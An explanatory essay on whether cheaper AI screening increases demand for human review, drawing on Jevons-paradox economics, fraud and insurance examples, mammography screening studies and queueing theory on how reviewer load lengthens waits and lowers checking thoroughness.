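# Does cheaper AI judgment increase the demand for human oversight?

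## What does it mean for cheaper judgment to increase demand for oversight?

Human oversight of AI means that people check, correct or approve an automated system's conclusions, usually before anyone acts on them. In many institutions, a program already sorts through more material than any staff could read and passes what looks important to a specialist. As AI improves, this sorting gets cheaper. Some people expect this to leave specialists with less to do, while others expect organisations to sort so much more material that specialists end up busier than before.

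Suppose a bank's fraud software scores 200,000 card payments a day and flags 500 as suspicious. For each flagged payment, an analyst looks at the customer's history, may make a phone call, and then releases the payment or blocks the card. The software's scoring is the *front-end judgment*, the first assessment of a case. The analyst does the *downstream review*, the expert work of confirming, correcting, deciding or acting that follows. The *flag rate* is the share of screened cases that the front end passes on to a person, here 0.25%. *Review capacity* is the number of hours of qualified attention available for review in a given period. If each case takes twelve minutes, the day's flags take 100 hours to review, and sixteen analysts who can each spend seven hours a day on review supply 112. The same two stages occur when a program reads a scan before a radiologist does, or checks a post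 before a moderator does.

Cheaper AI acts directly on the first stage only. Its effect on the second depends on how the two fit together.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. The same invention can substitute for some kinds of work and complement others. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the spreadsheet as an example. Before the late 1970s, bookkeepers recalculated their tables by hand whenever a figure changed. Spreadsheet software replaced that labour and made the accountants and analysts who used the results far more productive.

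Their account of AI is based on a distinction between prediction and judgment. Prediction uses the information one has to fill in information one lacks, such as that a payment is 90% likely to be fraudulent. Judgment, in their narrow sense, is working out what each action would be worth in each situation. For example, a bank must decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer at a petrol station compared with letting a thief spend $400. It has to weigh these errors against each other only because it doesn't know for certain which payments are fraudulent. The decision-maker picks the action *x* with the highest expected payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the unknown state of the world. Prediction improves the estimated probabilities of *θ*, and judgment determines *u*. In this vocabulary a fraud score is a prediction, although in everyday speech it is a first judgment of the case.

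The same three economists asked in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) whether better prediction makes human judgment more valuable, and found that it depends on what the judgment is for. Their model has a safe action, which always yields *S*, and a risky one, which yields *R* in a good state and *r* in a bad one, with *R* > *S* > *r*. The two states are equally likely, and the risky action yields less than *S* on average, so a decision-maker with no further information takes the safe action. Suppose that holding back a large, unusual transfer is worth 10 to the bank, and that releasing it is worth 14 if it is genuine and 0 if it is fraud. Releasing it without knowing which it is would be worth 7 on average, so the bank holds it.

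A person who reads the file may find a hidden opportunity that adds 8 to the value of releasing a genuine transfer (the customer will lose a house unless the money arrives today), or a hidden cost that subtracts 8 (the money is genuine, but a court order covers the account). Without a prediction, an opportunity raises the average value of releasing from 7 to 11, so the bank releases the transfer instead of holding it. A hidden cost changes nothing because the bank was already going to hold it. If a machine correctly identifies the transfer as genuine, releasing is worth 14 and the bank will release it even without finding an opportunity. A hidden cost, however, lowers the value to 6 and should stop the payment. Better prediction therefore substitutes for judgment that finds reasons to go ahead and complements judgment that finds reasons to stop. For a reviewer who is equally good at both,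 prediction and judgment are complements overall only if the potential loss from the risky action, *S* − *r*, is more than twice the potential gain, *R* − *S*. The example narrowly meets this condition, since the potential loss is 10 and twice the potential gain is 8.

Much of oversight is looking for reasons to stop, so this result favours the view that AI makes oversight more valuable. But a skill can become more valuable while people use it on fewer cases. In the same model, a person who oversees more kinds of cases judges each kind less well. The best policy is therefore for the person to concentrate on the cases where judgment matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some that the person would have decided better. Under certain conditions, better prediction increases the machine's share further.

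Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use examples of actual products to examine how AI affects human work. AI can replace people whose core skill is prediction, such as those who screen résumés. It can also make automating the decision worthwhile, as the mining company Rio Tinto did with self-driving trucks in remote Australia. It can improve a decision that stays with a human, as with a device that helps a brain surgeon judge, during the operation, whether tissue is likely to be cancerous. And it can let people make decisions that nobody made before because the uncertainty was too great. AI can also affect later stages of work. Software that picks out promising drug molecules makes laboratory testing more worthwhile, and so probably increases the demand for people to do it. In radiology, the usual example, the effect on demand for human work depends on whether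 faster reading brings in enough extra scans to offset the time saved on each. Agrawal and colleagues declined to predict the net effect on employment, and could find few tangible examples of wholly new tasks at the time.

### Jevons and the coal question

The idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its use comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question* (1865). British industry ran on good, cheap coal, and demand was rising while companies opened fewer new mines. *William Stanley Jevons' The Coal Question (1865), beyond the rebound effect* (Missemer, 2012) explains that Jevons feared coal would become expensive and Britain would lose its industrial lead. He did not expect the seams to run empty.

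Jevons argued that a better engine "will only accelerate anew the consumption of coal". An engine that needs less coal makes the work it does cheaper, so owners find more work for engines to do. The profits also feed the growth of other industries, which burn coal as well. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes Jevons calling the common reply, that better engines would make the coal last, "wholly a confusion of ideas". In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described Jevons's argument as "over-strained and exaggerated", a verdict that Clark and Foster (2001) repeat in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*.

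Energy economists now distinguish a partial rebound from a Jevons paradox, though people often confuse the two. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines the rebound effect as one minus the ratio of actual to potential savings. If a new engine could save 100 tonnes of coal and the country saves 70, the rebound is 30%. This is a partial rebound because people use engines more, but coal use still falls. A Jevons paradox occurs only when the rebound exceeds 100%. For example, if coal use instead rises by 20 tonnes, the actual saving is −20 tonnes and the rebound is 120%.

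Researchers still dispute how often this happens. In *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, Sorrell (2009) called the paradox extremely difficult to test. Stern reports that estimates of the direct effect, where people use more of the service that became cheaper, tend to be modest. Estimates for whole economies range from negative rebound to well over 100%, with some recent studies close to 100%.

The price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent, largely determines whether a direct rebound is partial or raises total use of a resource. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing. The estimate for Amazon's early service in 2013 is 1.2, while more recent studies give about 0.5 in one case and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 in another. Suppose a service comes to need half as much of a resource, and the service's price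 also halves. Total use of the resource then falls by about 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises by about 15% if it is 1.2. The recent figures therefore point to a partial rebound, even in computing, where people constantly invoke Jevons.

Oversight also differs from coal, which was both the resource that engines used more efficiently and the resource that Britain burned more of. At the bank, scoring gets cheaper, but the question is whether analysts spend more time on review. If the bank scores ten times as many payments, that is a rebound in scoring. Its analysts work longer only if the extra scoring produces enough extra flags and those flags take long enough to resolve.

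The parallel with coal is closer when AI speeds up the analysts themselves, because human time is then the resource each case uses less of. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for demand for an occupation to grow in that situation: customers must want much more of the work once it is cheaper, and technology must be a poor substitute for the human part. A related result in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) is that workers who get better at a task spend more time on it if the tasks in their job can substitute for one another, and less if each task has to meet a set standard. An analyst with a fixed number of flags to clear is closer to the second case.

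### Four functions with four costs

The newest version of the argument concerns evaluation. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a model that returns quick, cheap decisions with probabilities attached, for other software to act on. The company named it after Jevons and expects low prices to open up many new uses. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) treats that expectation as a hypothesis that holds only if organisations want more evaluation and the other costs of using it stay low. The essay is conceptual and has no data of its own. Its most useful part divides decision-making into four functions.

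*Prediction* means estimating what is likely to be true, for example that a payment is probably fraudulent. *Evaluation* means checking a case against a criterion, such as the bank's definition of a suspicious payment. *Organisational judgment* means deciding which grounds should count and what to conclude from them. A bank might have to decide whether to treat frequent small transfers abroad as a warning sign, when many honest customers send money to their families. *Authorisation* means deciding whether those grounds are sufficient for someone with the power to commit the organisation to do so, for example by closing an account.

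A model like Jev mainly makes the first two cheaper. Applying a criterion a million times costs little once someone has written it, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right criterion, assemble the evidence, handle the exceptions and correct the mistakes. Extra evaluations also add less information than one might hope. Hill cites an experiment in which nine leading language models judged the same material but supplied only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same errors.

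The functions also overlap at the confidence threshold below which the software refers a case to a person. Raising or lowering it changes how many cases reach the analysts and which decisions they make, even if the bank's rules still name the same people as responsible. Engineers may nonetheless regard it as a technical setting.

### Three meanings of "more demand"

The claim that AI increases demand for oversight can mean that more cases need human review, that human review takes more hours in total, or that reviewers become scarcer. These three measures can move in different directions at a single bank.

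Demand in the first sense rises when the front end sends more cases to people. If new software raises the flag rate from 0.25% to 0.45%, analysts receive 900 cases a day instead of 500. We could measure this by comparing counts of screened and flagged cases from before and after the change, as long as the definition of a case stays the same. If the new software bundled ten alerts on one card into a single case, the case count would fall even if the analyst still had to read all ten alerts.

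The number of cases and the hours spent reviewing them can move in opposite directions. If the software also gathers the customer's history and cuts each review from twelve minutes to five, the 900 cases take 75 hours, down from 100. Software that settles the easy cases itself might leave only 300 hard ones, which take 125 hours at 25 minutes each. Showing a change in hours therefore requires records of the time people spend per case. Those records have to cover staff outside the fraud team, because the flags also create work for the call centre if more customers ring about blocked cards.

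The third sense concerns price and waiting. When a bank needs more hours of oversight than it can hire people to provide, the hours worked cannot rise by much, and the result is overtime, higher salaries or a growing backlog. Pay and waiting times are therefore evidence of demand, but only when read alongside hours worked. Rising pay probably reflects greater demand if hours are rising too, but if hours are falling, it is more likely that there are fewer qualified people.

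For this reason, a shortage of experts is weak evidence about AI's effect on demand. In the earlier example, where 900 cases take 75 hours, if six of the sixteen analysts leave, the remaining ten supply only 70 hours a day and the queue grows each day. The software cut the hours needed by a quarter, so the queue would grow faster without it. But a visitor who saw new AI, nearly twice as many alerts, a backlog and unfilled vacancies might well blame the software. A shortage of radiologists could likewise come from too few training places, from retirements, or from an ageing population that needs more scans.

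Organisations that are short of staff have the most reason to buy AI, so a staff shortage may be a cause of AI adoption rather than a result of it. To attribute extra work to the technology, researchers need to compare similar sites with and without it, or sites that received it earlier and later for reasons unrelated to staffing, and measure cases, hours and waits at all of them. Hill suggests studying workplaces before and after they move from checking a sample to checking everything, and recording how work shifts between roles as well as how much labour the organisation saves.

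Little evidence of this kind exists for the economy as a whole. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) finds that human work moves towards verification and oversight in experiments, but that this barely shows in labour-market data. The shift may be small so far, and it may also be hard to see in statistics that count people by occupation, because an analyst who spends the whole day checking a machine's output is still counted as an analyst.

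## When does cheaper screening create more expert work, and when less?

The time that experts spend on review is the product of three numbers:

*H* = *N* × *f* × *t*

*N* is the number of cases screened, *f* is the flag rate, *t* is the average time an expert spends on a flagged case, and *H* is the total expert time. With the bank's original figures, 200,000 × 0.25% × 12 minutes gives 100 hours a day, as before. The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict on its own whether AI will add or remove expert work. Anyone who expects either must expect at least one of *N*, *f* and *t* to change.

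Cheaper AI tends to raise *N*, because some cases that were not worth screening at the old price now are. The flag rate depends on how strictly the organisation sets its threshold and how common its target is. Time per case could fall if software speeds up reviews, or rise if it leaves experts with only the hard cases. Because these three terms multiply, moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If all three rise by half, experts have more than three times as much work.

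### The same software at two insurers

Two hypothetical insurers each receive 10,000 claims a month and check them for fraud. At the first, examiners spend two minutes reading each claim, or 20,000 minutes in total. The insurer then buys software that screens every claim and flags 10% for examiners to read. These are the harder claims, and each takes six minutes. The examiners' work falls by 70%, to 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 minutes. The number of claims would have to grow more than 3.3-fold, past 33,000 a month, before they had more work than at the start.

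The second insurer never had enough examiners to read every claim. They read a random sample of 1,000, also at two minutes each, and the company paid the other 9,000 unread. With the same software and settings, it also gets 1,000 flags and 6,000 minutes of expert work. Its examiners previously spent 2,000 minutes, so its expert time has tripled.

Once the software is running, the two companies do the same thing, but at the first, AI replaced reading that experts used to do, while at the second it screens claims that nobody used to read. With these figures, an insurer saves expert time if its examiners used to read more than 30% of claims, and needs more if they read less than that. The 30% threshold is the flag rate multiplied by the ratio of the new review time to the old (0.1 × 6 ÷ 2).

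The second insurer's examiners find more fraud in the extra hours. If 1% of claims are fraudulent and the software flags 90% of those, the flags contain 90 of the month's 100 frauds, while the old sample contained about 10. If examiners recognise every fraud they read, the expert time per fraud found falls from 200 minutes to about 67. Total expert time triples only because the company decides to review every flag. Its examiners could stay within 2,000 minutes by reviewing only the 333 claims with the highest scores, and they would probably still find more fraud than the random sample did.

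At the first insurer, however, nobody now reads the ten fraudulent claims that the software misses. If examiners also read a random 1,000 of the unflagged claims to check for such misses, their total time rises from 6,000 minutes to 8,000.

In European breast screening, where two radiologists usually read every mammogram, AI mostly replaces human readings, but the same clinic can also use it in a way that adds them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 arrangements using the scans of 10,889 women in one Scottish region. In a simulation where the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, the number of human readings fell by up to 44%. When the software instead rechecked scans that both readers had already passed, the number rose by 6%, or by 4% at a stricter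 threshold.

### How many cases the software flags

Screening software usually produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores require human review. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimated the effect of different cut-offs on 99,489 examinations in the Norwegian breast screening programme. If radiologists had skipped every examination with an AI score of 5 or less, they would have had 55.4% fewer to read, but the skipped examinations would have included 15 of the 688 cancers that screening found. Skipping scores up to 7 would have removed 70.8% of the examinations, including 21 of the cancers.

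Moving the cut-off therefore lowers the flag rate from about 45% to 29%. For each of the six additional cancers missed, radiologists avoid reading about 2,550 examinations. The study also tried a looser rule that skipped scores up to 9 for women with denser breasts. Compared with skipping scores up to 7 for everyone, this rule spared radiologists another 6,172 examinations but missed another 12 cancers, or one for every 514 examinations. The choice of cut-off can't be settled on technical grounds alone, so a hospital that is short of radiologists and one that fears lawsuits could buy the same product and end up with very different amounts of review.

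The flag rate also depends on prevalence, the share of screened cases that are true cases. A program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90% of true cases and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged. The table shows its results for 100,000 cases when the condition is fairly uncommon and when it is rare.

| Per 100,000 cases screened | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
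| True cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 900 | 180 |
| False positives | 4,950 | 4,990 |
| All flags | 5,850 | 5,170 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 3.5% |

The number of true cases falls by 80%, but the number of flags falls by only 12%. A reviewer goes through 6.5 flags to find one true case at the higher prevalence, and almost 29 at the lower. The number of flags falls so little because nearly all of them come from cases with nothing wrong. Those cases are the great majority, and the 5% of them that get flagged come to about 5,000 whether there are a thousand true cases or none.

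Organisations tend to screen first where they expect to find the most problems. When AI makes screening cheaper, they extend it to cases where problems are rarer. Suppose an insurer already screens 100,000 large claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and adds 100,000 small ones, of which 0.2% are. The screen catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. Flags increase by 88%, from 5,850 to 11,020, but the frauds among them increase by only 20%, from 900 to 1,080, so most of the added expert work is clearing honest customers.

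More accurate screening, by contrast, reduces expert work. If specificity rises from 95% to 99%, the flags on the large claims fall from 5,850 to 1,890, with no loss of true cases. The insurer would also need a specificity of about 99% on the small claims to keep the ratio there at 6.5 flags per fraud. AI models have been getting both cheaper and more accurate, and these changes can have opposite effects on reviewers' workload, so a forecast based on falling prices alone is incomplete.

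The calculation also treats error rates as fixed, but those of human readers seem to shift with prevalence. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' readings of a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers to the original screening assessments. Sensitivity was markedly lower and specificity markedly higher in the original screening, where cancer was rare. The test readers did not have earlier images to compare, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, people who review 29 flags for each true case may become quicker to dismiss them, which would save time but lead them to miss some true cases.

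### How long each flag takes

In the insurance example, review time rose from two minutes to six because the software had removed the easy claims. Data from German breast screening show a milder version of this. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), an AI system tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read every examination, spending a mean of 39 seconds on those with the tag and 67 seconds on the rest.

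Based on these figures, if radiologists stopped reading the tagged examinations, *t* would rise by a third, from the overall average of about 50 seconds to 67 seconds. Removing 59% of the cases would therefore remove only 46% of the reading time. This difference may overstate how much easier the tagged examinations were, because the radiologists could see the tag and may have read faster as a result.

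However, flagged cases can be quick to review. The Scottish software rechecked scans that two readers had already passed and flagged 1,345 of them. De Vries and colleagues found that reviewers dealt with 63% of these in half a minute or less. The reviewers recalled only 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, an earlier mammogram showed that nothing notable had changed. Reviewers can dismiss a false positive quickly when they have the evidence to rule it out at hand, but it takes longer at the bank, where an analyst may have to telephone the customer.

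AI can also speed up the review. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, AI assistance saved an average of 18.0 seconds per mammogram without cancer and 11.1 seconds per mammogram with cancer. A clinic that uses one program to remove normal scans and another to speed up reading is therefore unlikely to get the full benefit of both, because the first removes many of the scans on which the second saves the most time.

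Experts may also choose to spend longer on each case. In Imas's essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a job consists of several tasks that all have to go well for the result to be worth anything. If a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend the freed hours doing the others better. An examiner who no longer reads 9,000 routine claims might spend fifteen minutes on each suspicious one instead of six. The insurer would then need 15,000 minutes, and most of the saving would go into more careful review.

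Finally, *H* covers only one part of an expert's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI at Norwegian breast centres would halve screen-reading work. The effect on radiologists' overall workload would be only low to moderate, because reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds and they spend much of their time on other duties.

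### How price affects volume

So far *N* has been a number that someone simply chose. In practice it depends on what screening costs, and part of that cost is the experts' time. The full price of screening one case is

*p* = *m* + *f* × *t* × *w*

where *m* is the machine cost and *w* is what a minute of expert time costs. Suppose an analyst costs the bank $1 a minute. A twelve-minute review then costs $12, and since one payment in 400 needs a review, analysts add 3 cents to the cost of screening each payment.

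Suppose first that only the machine cost falls. The flag rate and the time per flag stay the same, so expert hours rise in proportion to the number of cases. If the lower price leads the bank to screen 1% more payments of the same kind, its analysts work 1% longer. Any increase in screening adds to their work, even if demand is not very sensitive to price. If the bank screens no more payments than before, for example because it already screens all of them, their hours stay the same.

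When AI shortens each expert review, it also lowers the price, which brings in more cases. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the net effect on hours worked for an industry where labour makes up the whole price. If a worker on wage *w* produces *A* units an hour, each unit costs *p* = *w*/*A*. Customers buy *D*(*p*) units, which take *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A* hours to make. When productivity *A* rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1% and sales rise by about *ε*%, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. Hours therefore change by about (*ε* − 1)%, so they grow only if *ε* is greater than one.

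This is the condition for a Jevons paradox, with labour in place of coal. Energy economists use the same equation. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) notes that they call the result "backfire" when the elasticity exceeds one. Most of the long-run estimates it cites for energy are between 0.3 and 0.4, well below one.

Cotton cloth met the condition for a long time. Bessen reports that during the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so the work required more than tripled. Later the effect reversed, and the number of production workers in the US broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes this partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand. When cloth was expensive, people had many uses for it that they could not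 afford. Once they could afford most of those uses, further price cuts raised sales very little. If screening follows the same course, its largest effect on expert hours should come early, in organisations that currently check very little.

Experts' time is rarely the whole price of screening, which makes the condition harder to meet. If it makes up a share *h* of the price, a 1% cut in review time lowers the price by only *h*%, and expert hours rise only if *ε* × *h* is greater than one. If experts' time is half the price, the elasticity must exceed two. Even an elasticity above one may not protect jobs when firms can fill them with AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates such a labour market. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 at 8.

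The experts' share of the price also limits how far cheap software can increase volume. Suppose the bank pays 6 cents to screen a payment, 3 for the machine and 3 for the analysts. If the machine becomes free, the price halves, and after that only fewer flags, quicker reviews or cheaper experts can lower it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the bank would screen about 41% more payments, and with an elasticity of 1.2 about 130% more. If the machine had cost 27 cents at first, the price would have fallen tenfold, from 30 cents to 3, and the bank would screen about three times as many payments at the lower elasticity and about sixteen times as many at the higher one.

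Dimitropoulos and Sorrell make a similar point about energy. Studies that count only fuel savings tend to overestimate the rebound because they leave out other costs. A British household had to pay £200 to £300 extra for an efficient boiler, and a driver with a more economical car still has to spend time driving. Some of the human work in screening may be just as hard to avoid. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, assumes that part of evaluation stays human however capable AI becomes, because organisations cannot fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgment.

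The cost of review limits volume only if whoever sets the volume also pays for the review. The bank pays for both its software and its analysts. A scientific journal has less control over how much it has to review. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) notes that the claims a journal has to check multiply as plausible ones become easier to produce.

Little is known about how strongly demand for AI screening responds to price. Economists have studied rebound in energy use for decades, but even there, *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) found no estimates specific to AI for the commercial, industrial and transport sectors it covers. It used figures from older technologies instead, with wide margins of uncertainty.

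### From more screening to more human judgment

Hill's Jevons hypothesis is that organisations will use more machine evaluation in total if its cost and delay fall far enough, if they want to do much more checking than they can now afford, and if the other costs of using the results do not outweigh the savings. A firm that checked a tenth of its transactions could then check them all, as the second insurer did. Volume can keep growing even after a firm checks everything, because it could also judge each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, examine work in progress as well as finished work, or have one program check another.

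Cheaper screening may not create more expert work if an organisation has little unmet need for checking or learns little from the extra checks. Connecting the software to the organisation's systems and reviewing its output may cost more than the software. Laws or professional rules may restrict automation, and managers may not trust the results. Routine checks may also become plentiful while difficult, high-stakes ones remain scarce.

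The need for human review is one reason screening volume may not grow, which complicates the Jevons argument that cheaper screening will make experts busier. If each screened case creates a lot of expert work, that work keeps the price high and organisations have little reason to screen more. If each case creates very little, screening can expand freely, but it has to expand enormously to create much expert work. The prediction is more plausible where software makes up most of the price and many cases currently go unchecked.

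Hill's hypothesis is about *N*, and extending it to human judgment requires a further inference. Wider screening may reveal exceptions, disagreements and conflicts between criteria that nobody had noticed because nobody had checked. If even a small share of a much larger number of cases needs a person's attention, total human review could rise. Hill calls this "a deduction, not an established general empirical result", and adds that better automation could equally reduce the total. The outcome depends on the volume of evaluation (*N*), the rate of exceptions (*f*), the effort needed to resolve each one (*t*) and the design of the workflow.

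Chang (2026) is more confident, arguing in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* that AI will expand legal work and create new kinds of it, partly because greater efficiency makes legal services cheaper. A lower price alone does not show that legal work will grow. If lawyers' time makes up most of a legal bill, Bessen's condition applies almost unchanged, and total hours grow only if clients' use of legal services rises by a larger percentage than the price falls.

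All these calculations give the hours that review would require, but an organisation may not supply them. Gan models what happens when the volume of work grows while review capacity stays fixed. If machines can do 20% of the checking alone and staff can handle half of the remainder, the organisation checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the output. If the volume doubles, staff can handle only a quarter of the remainder, and the share checked falls to 40%. An organisation that insists on checking everything has to let cases queue instead. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that average waits can lengthen even while AI reduces average human time per task.

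## What happens when reviewers near full load?

Waits get longer well before reviewers run out of hours. *Load* is the share of review capacity that arriving work takes up. At the bank in the earlier example, 500 flags a day take 100 of the analysts' 112 available hours, so the load is 89%. The backlog grows while load is above 100%. Below that, the analysts can eventually clear everything, but a customer whose card is on hold may still wait a long time, because flags arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others.

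### Why waits grow so steeply

Suppose one reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random, and a review lasts six minutes on average. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are long. The average wait before a review starts is then six minutes multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load).

| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
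| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes |
| 99% | 594 minutes |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% gives the reviewer 19% more work and makes the wait almost five times as long. At 80%, the reviewer has nothing to do for a fifth of the day, and this slack clears the backlog after a busy spell. At 95%, the reviewer has only a quarter as much slack, so a backlog takes about four times as long to clear, and another busy spell may well begin before then. The reviewer also can't save a quiet hour in the morning for a rush in the afternoon. When several reviewers share one queue, waits are shorter at the same load but still climb steeply as the load approaches 100%.

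The mathematicians Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out the average wait for review times of any distribution in the early 1930s. For a single reviewer and random arrivals, it is

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*

Here *ρ* is the load and *s* is the average review time. The middle term depends on how much review times vary, with *c*² being their variance divided by the square of their average. *c*² is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution. At 80% load, the wait would therefore fall from 24 minutes to 12 if every review took exactly six minutes, and rise to two hours if *c*² were 9 with the same average.

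Variation matters this much because a long review holds up every case behind it, and a new case is more likely to arrive during a long review than during a short one. Uneven arrivals also lengthen waits. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but flags often come in bursts, for example when fraudsters try hundreds of stolen cards in one evening. A later approximation by John Kingman replaces the 1 in the middle term with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are. If that measure were 4, the 24-minute wait would become about an hour.

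### Faster tasks and longer waits

In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo apply the formula to work that AI drafts and people check. Drafting takes almost no human time. A reviewer spends *r* minutes checking the draft, and if the reviewer misses an error, correcting it later takes another *R* minutes. The total human time is *r* + *MR*, where *M* is 1 if the reviewer misses an error and 0 otherwise. Most tasks take much less time than before but a few take much more, so the average can fall while the variation rises enough to lengthen the queue.

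Suppose a reviewer needs exactly ten minutes to do a task by hand. With AI, each task takes two minutes to check, and one in twenty also needs 100 minutes of rework. The average is 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 minutes, a saving of 30%.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Variation in task time (*c*²) | 0 | 9.7 |
| **One task every 20 minutes** | | |
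| Load | 50% | 35% |
| Average wait | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **0.095 tasks a minute (one every 10.5 minutes)** | | |
| Load | 95% | 66.5% |
| Average wait | 95 minutes | 74 minutes |

At the slower pace, a reviewer working by hand has plenty of spare time and hardly any queue, so saving three minutes per task barely shortens the wait. The long cases, however, create a queue because they occupy the reviewer about a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of new tasks arrive while one is under way.

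At the faster pace, the reviewer working by hand is close to full load, where a small reduction in load shortens waits a great deal. AI lowers the load from 95% to 66.5%, which cuts the first term of the formula from 19 to about 2, enough to outweigh the increase in variation. With these numbers, AI starts to shorten waits once the manual load passes about 93%. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, where task times with AI vary much less, the threshold is 76%.

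AI is thus most likely to lengthen waits in a team that was coping well without it. A manager who tracked only the average time per task would see the same 30% saving at both paces. The saving would look even larger if another department, customers or next year's auditors did the rework, because the reviewer would then record two minutes per task.

The model is theoretical, and its results depend on how often rework occurs and how long it lasts, which few organisations record. In the model, the reviewer also takes tasks in order and finishes each one, including any rework, before starting the next. A real team could avoid much of the delay by setting the long cases aside and clearing the two-minute checks first.

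### When AI relieves an overloaded team

If 0.11 tasks arrive per minute, doing them by hand takes 110% of the reviewer's time, so the backlog grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo derive two conditions for AI to stabilise such a queue.

The first is that AI must reduce the total human time per task, so checking time plus expected rework must be less than the time the task takes by hand. In the example, 2 + 5 is less than 10. If more than 8% of drafts needed rework instead of 5%, AI would add to the reviewer's load however quickly it produced the drafts.

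The second is that enough of the work must go through AI. The minimum share is

*x* = (*λτ*ₕ − *C*) / (*λ*(*τ*ₕ − *τ*ₐ))

where *λ* is the arrival rate, *τ*ₕ and *τ*ₐ are the average human times by hand and with AI, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, here one minute of attention per minute. The top line is the excess work, and the bottom line is the work that AI would save if it handled every task. In the example this gives 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%. A share barely above 30% stops the backlog from growing without limit but leaves the load just under 100%, so waits remain enormous. If half of the tasks go through AI, the average wait is about 264 minutes, and if all of them do, about 125.

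More careful checking can also shorten a queue, although reviewers under pressure have a reason to check less. If two extra minutes on each draft halved the chance of rework, the average human time would fall from 7 minutes to 6.5, and the wait at the slower pace would fall from 20 minutes to about 11.

### What gives way when there is too much to check

An organisation with more work than its reviewers can handle may let cases wait, leave some unchecked, or spend less time on each. Gan expresses the share of output that it can check as

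*φ* = min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V*/(*tG*)}

Here *m* is the share of items that machines can check alone, *V* is the available human time, *t* is the human time each item needs and *G* is the number of items. In Gan's example, described earlier, doubling the volume cuts the checked share from 60% to 40%. If there were 100 items at first, the number checked rises by a third, from 60 to 80, but the number unchecked triples, from 40 to 120. If machines could do all the checking, extra volume would not lower the checked share.

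The damage depends heavily on which items go unchecked, which the equation does not specify. In the second part of their model, Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Checking removes the remaining risk at a steady rate *κ*, an escaped error causes a loss *K*, and a minute of the reviewer's time is worth *θ*, which includes the loss from keeping other tasks waiting. Checking a draft is worthwhile only if *π* is greater than *θ*/(*κK*).

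Suppose an error that gets past the reviewer costs $400 and *κ* is 0.5, so that each minute of checking removes about 39% of the remaining risk. On a quiet day, a minute of the reviewer's time costs $2, and the reviewer checks any draft with more than a 1% risk of error. A draft with a 10% risk gets 4.6 minutes, which reduces the risk to 1%. On a busy day, a long queue raises the cost of a minute to $10, and the reviewer approves drafts with less than a 5% risk without reading them. A draft with a 10% risk now gets 1.4 minutes, which reduces the risk only to 5%.

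The reviewer in this model checks less because that is the right response to the harm caused by delay, given the number of reviewers, and not out of laziness or bias. But that harm depends on how much checking there is to do. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in a numerical example, the queue grew and the threshold for checking rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore let more doubtful work through even though such work had become more common. A fixed threshold is also unsafe where people are trying to get past it, because a fraudster who learns where it is can stay just below it. Checking some low-risk cases at random would make this harder.

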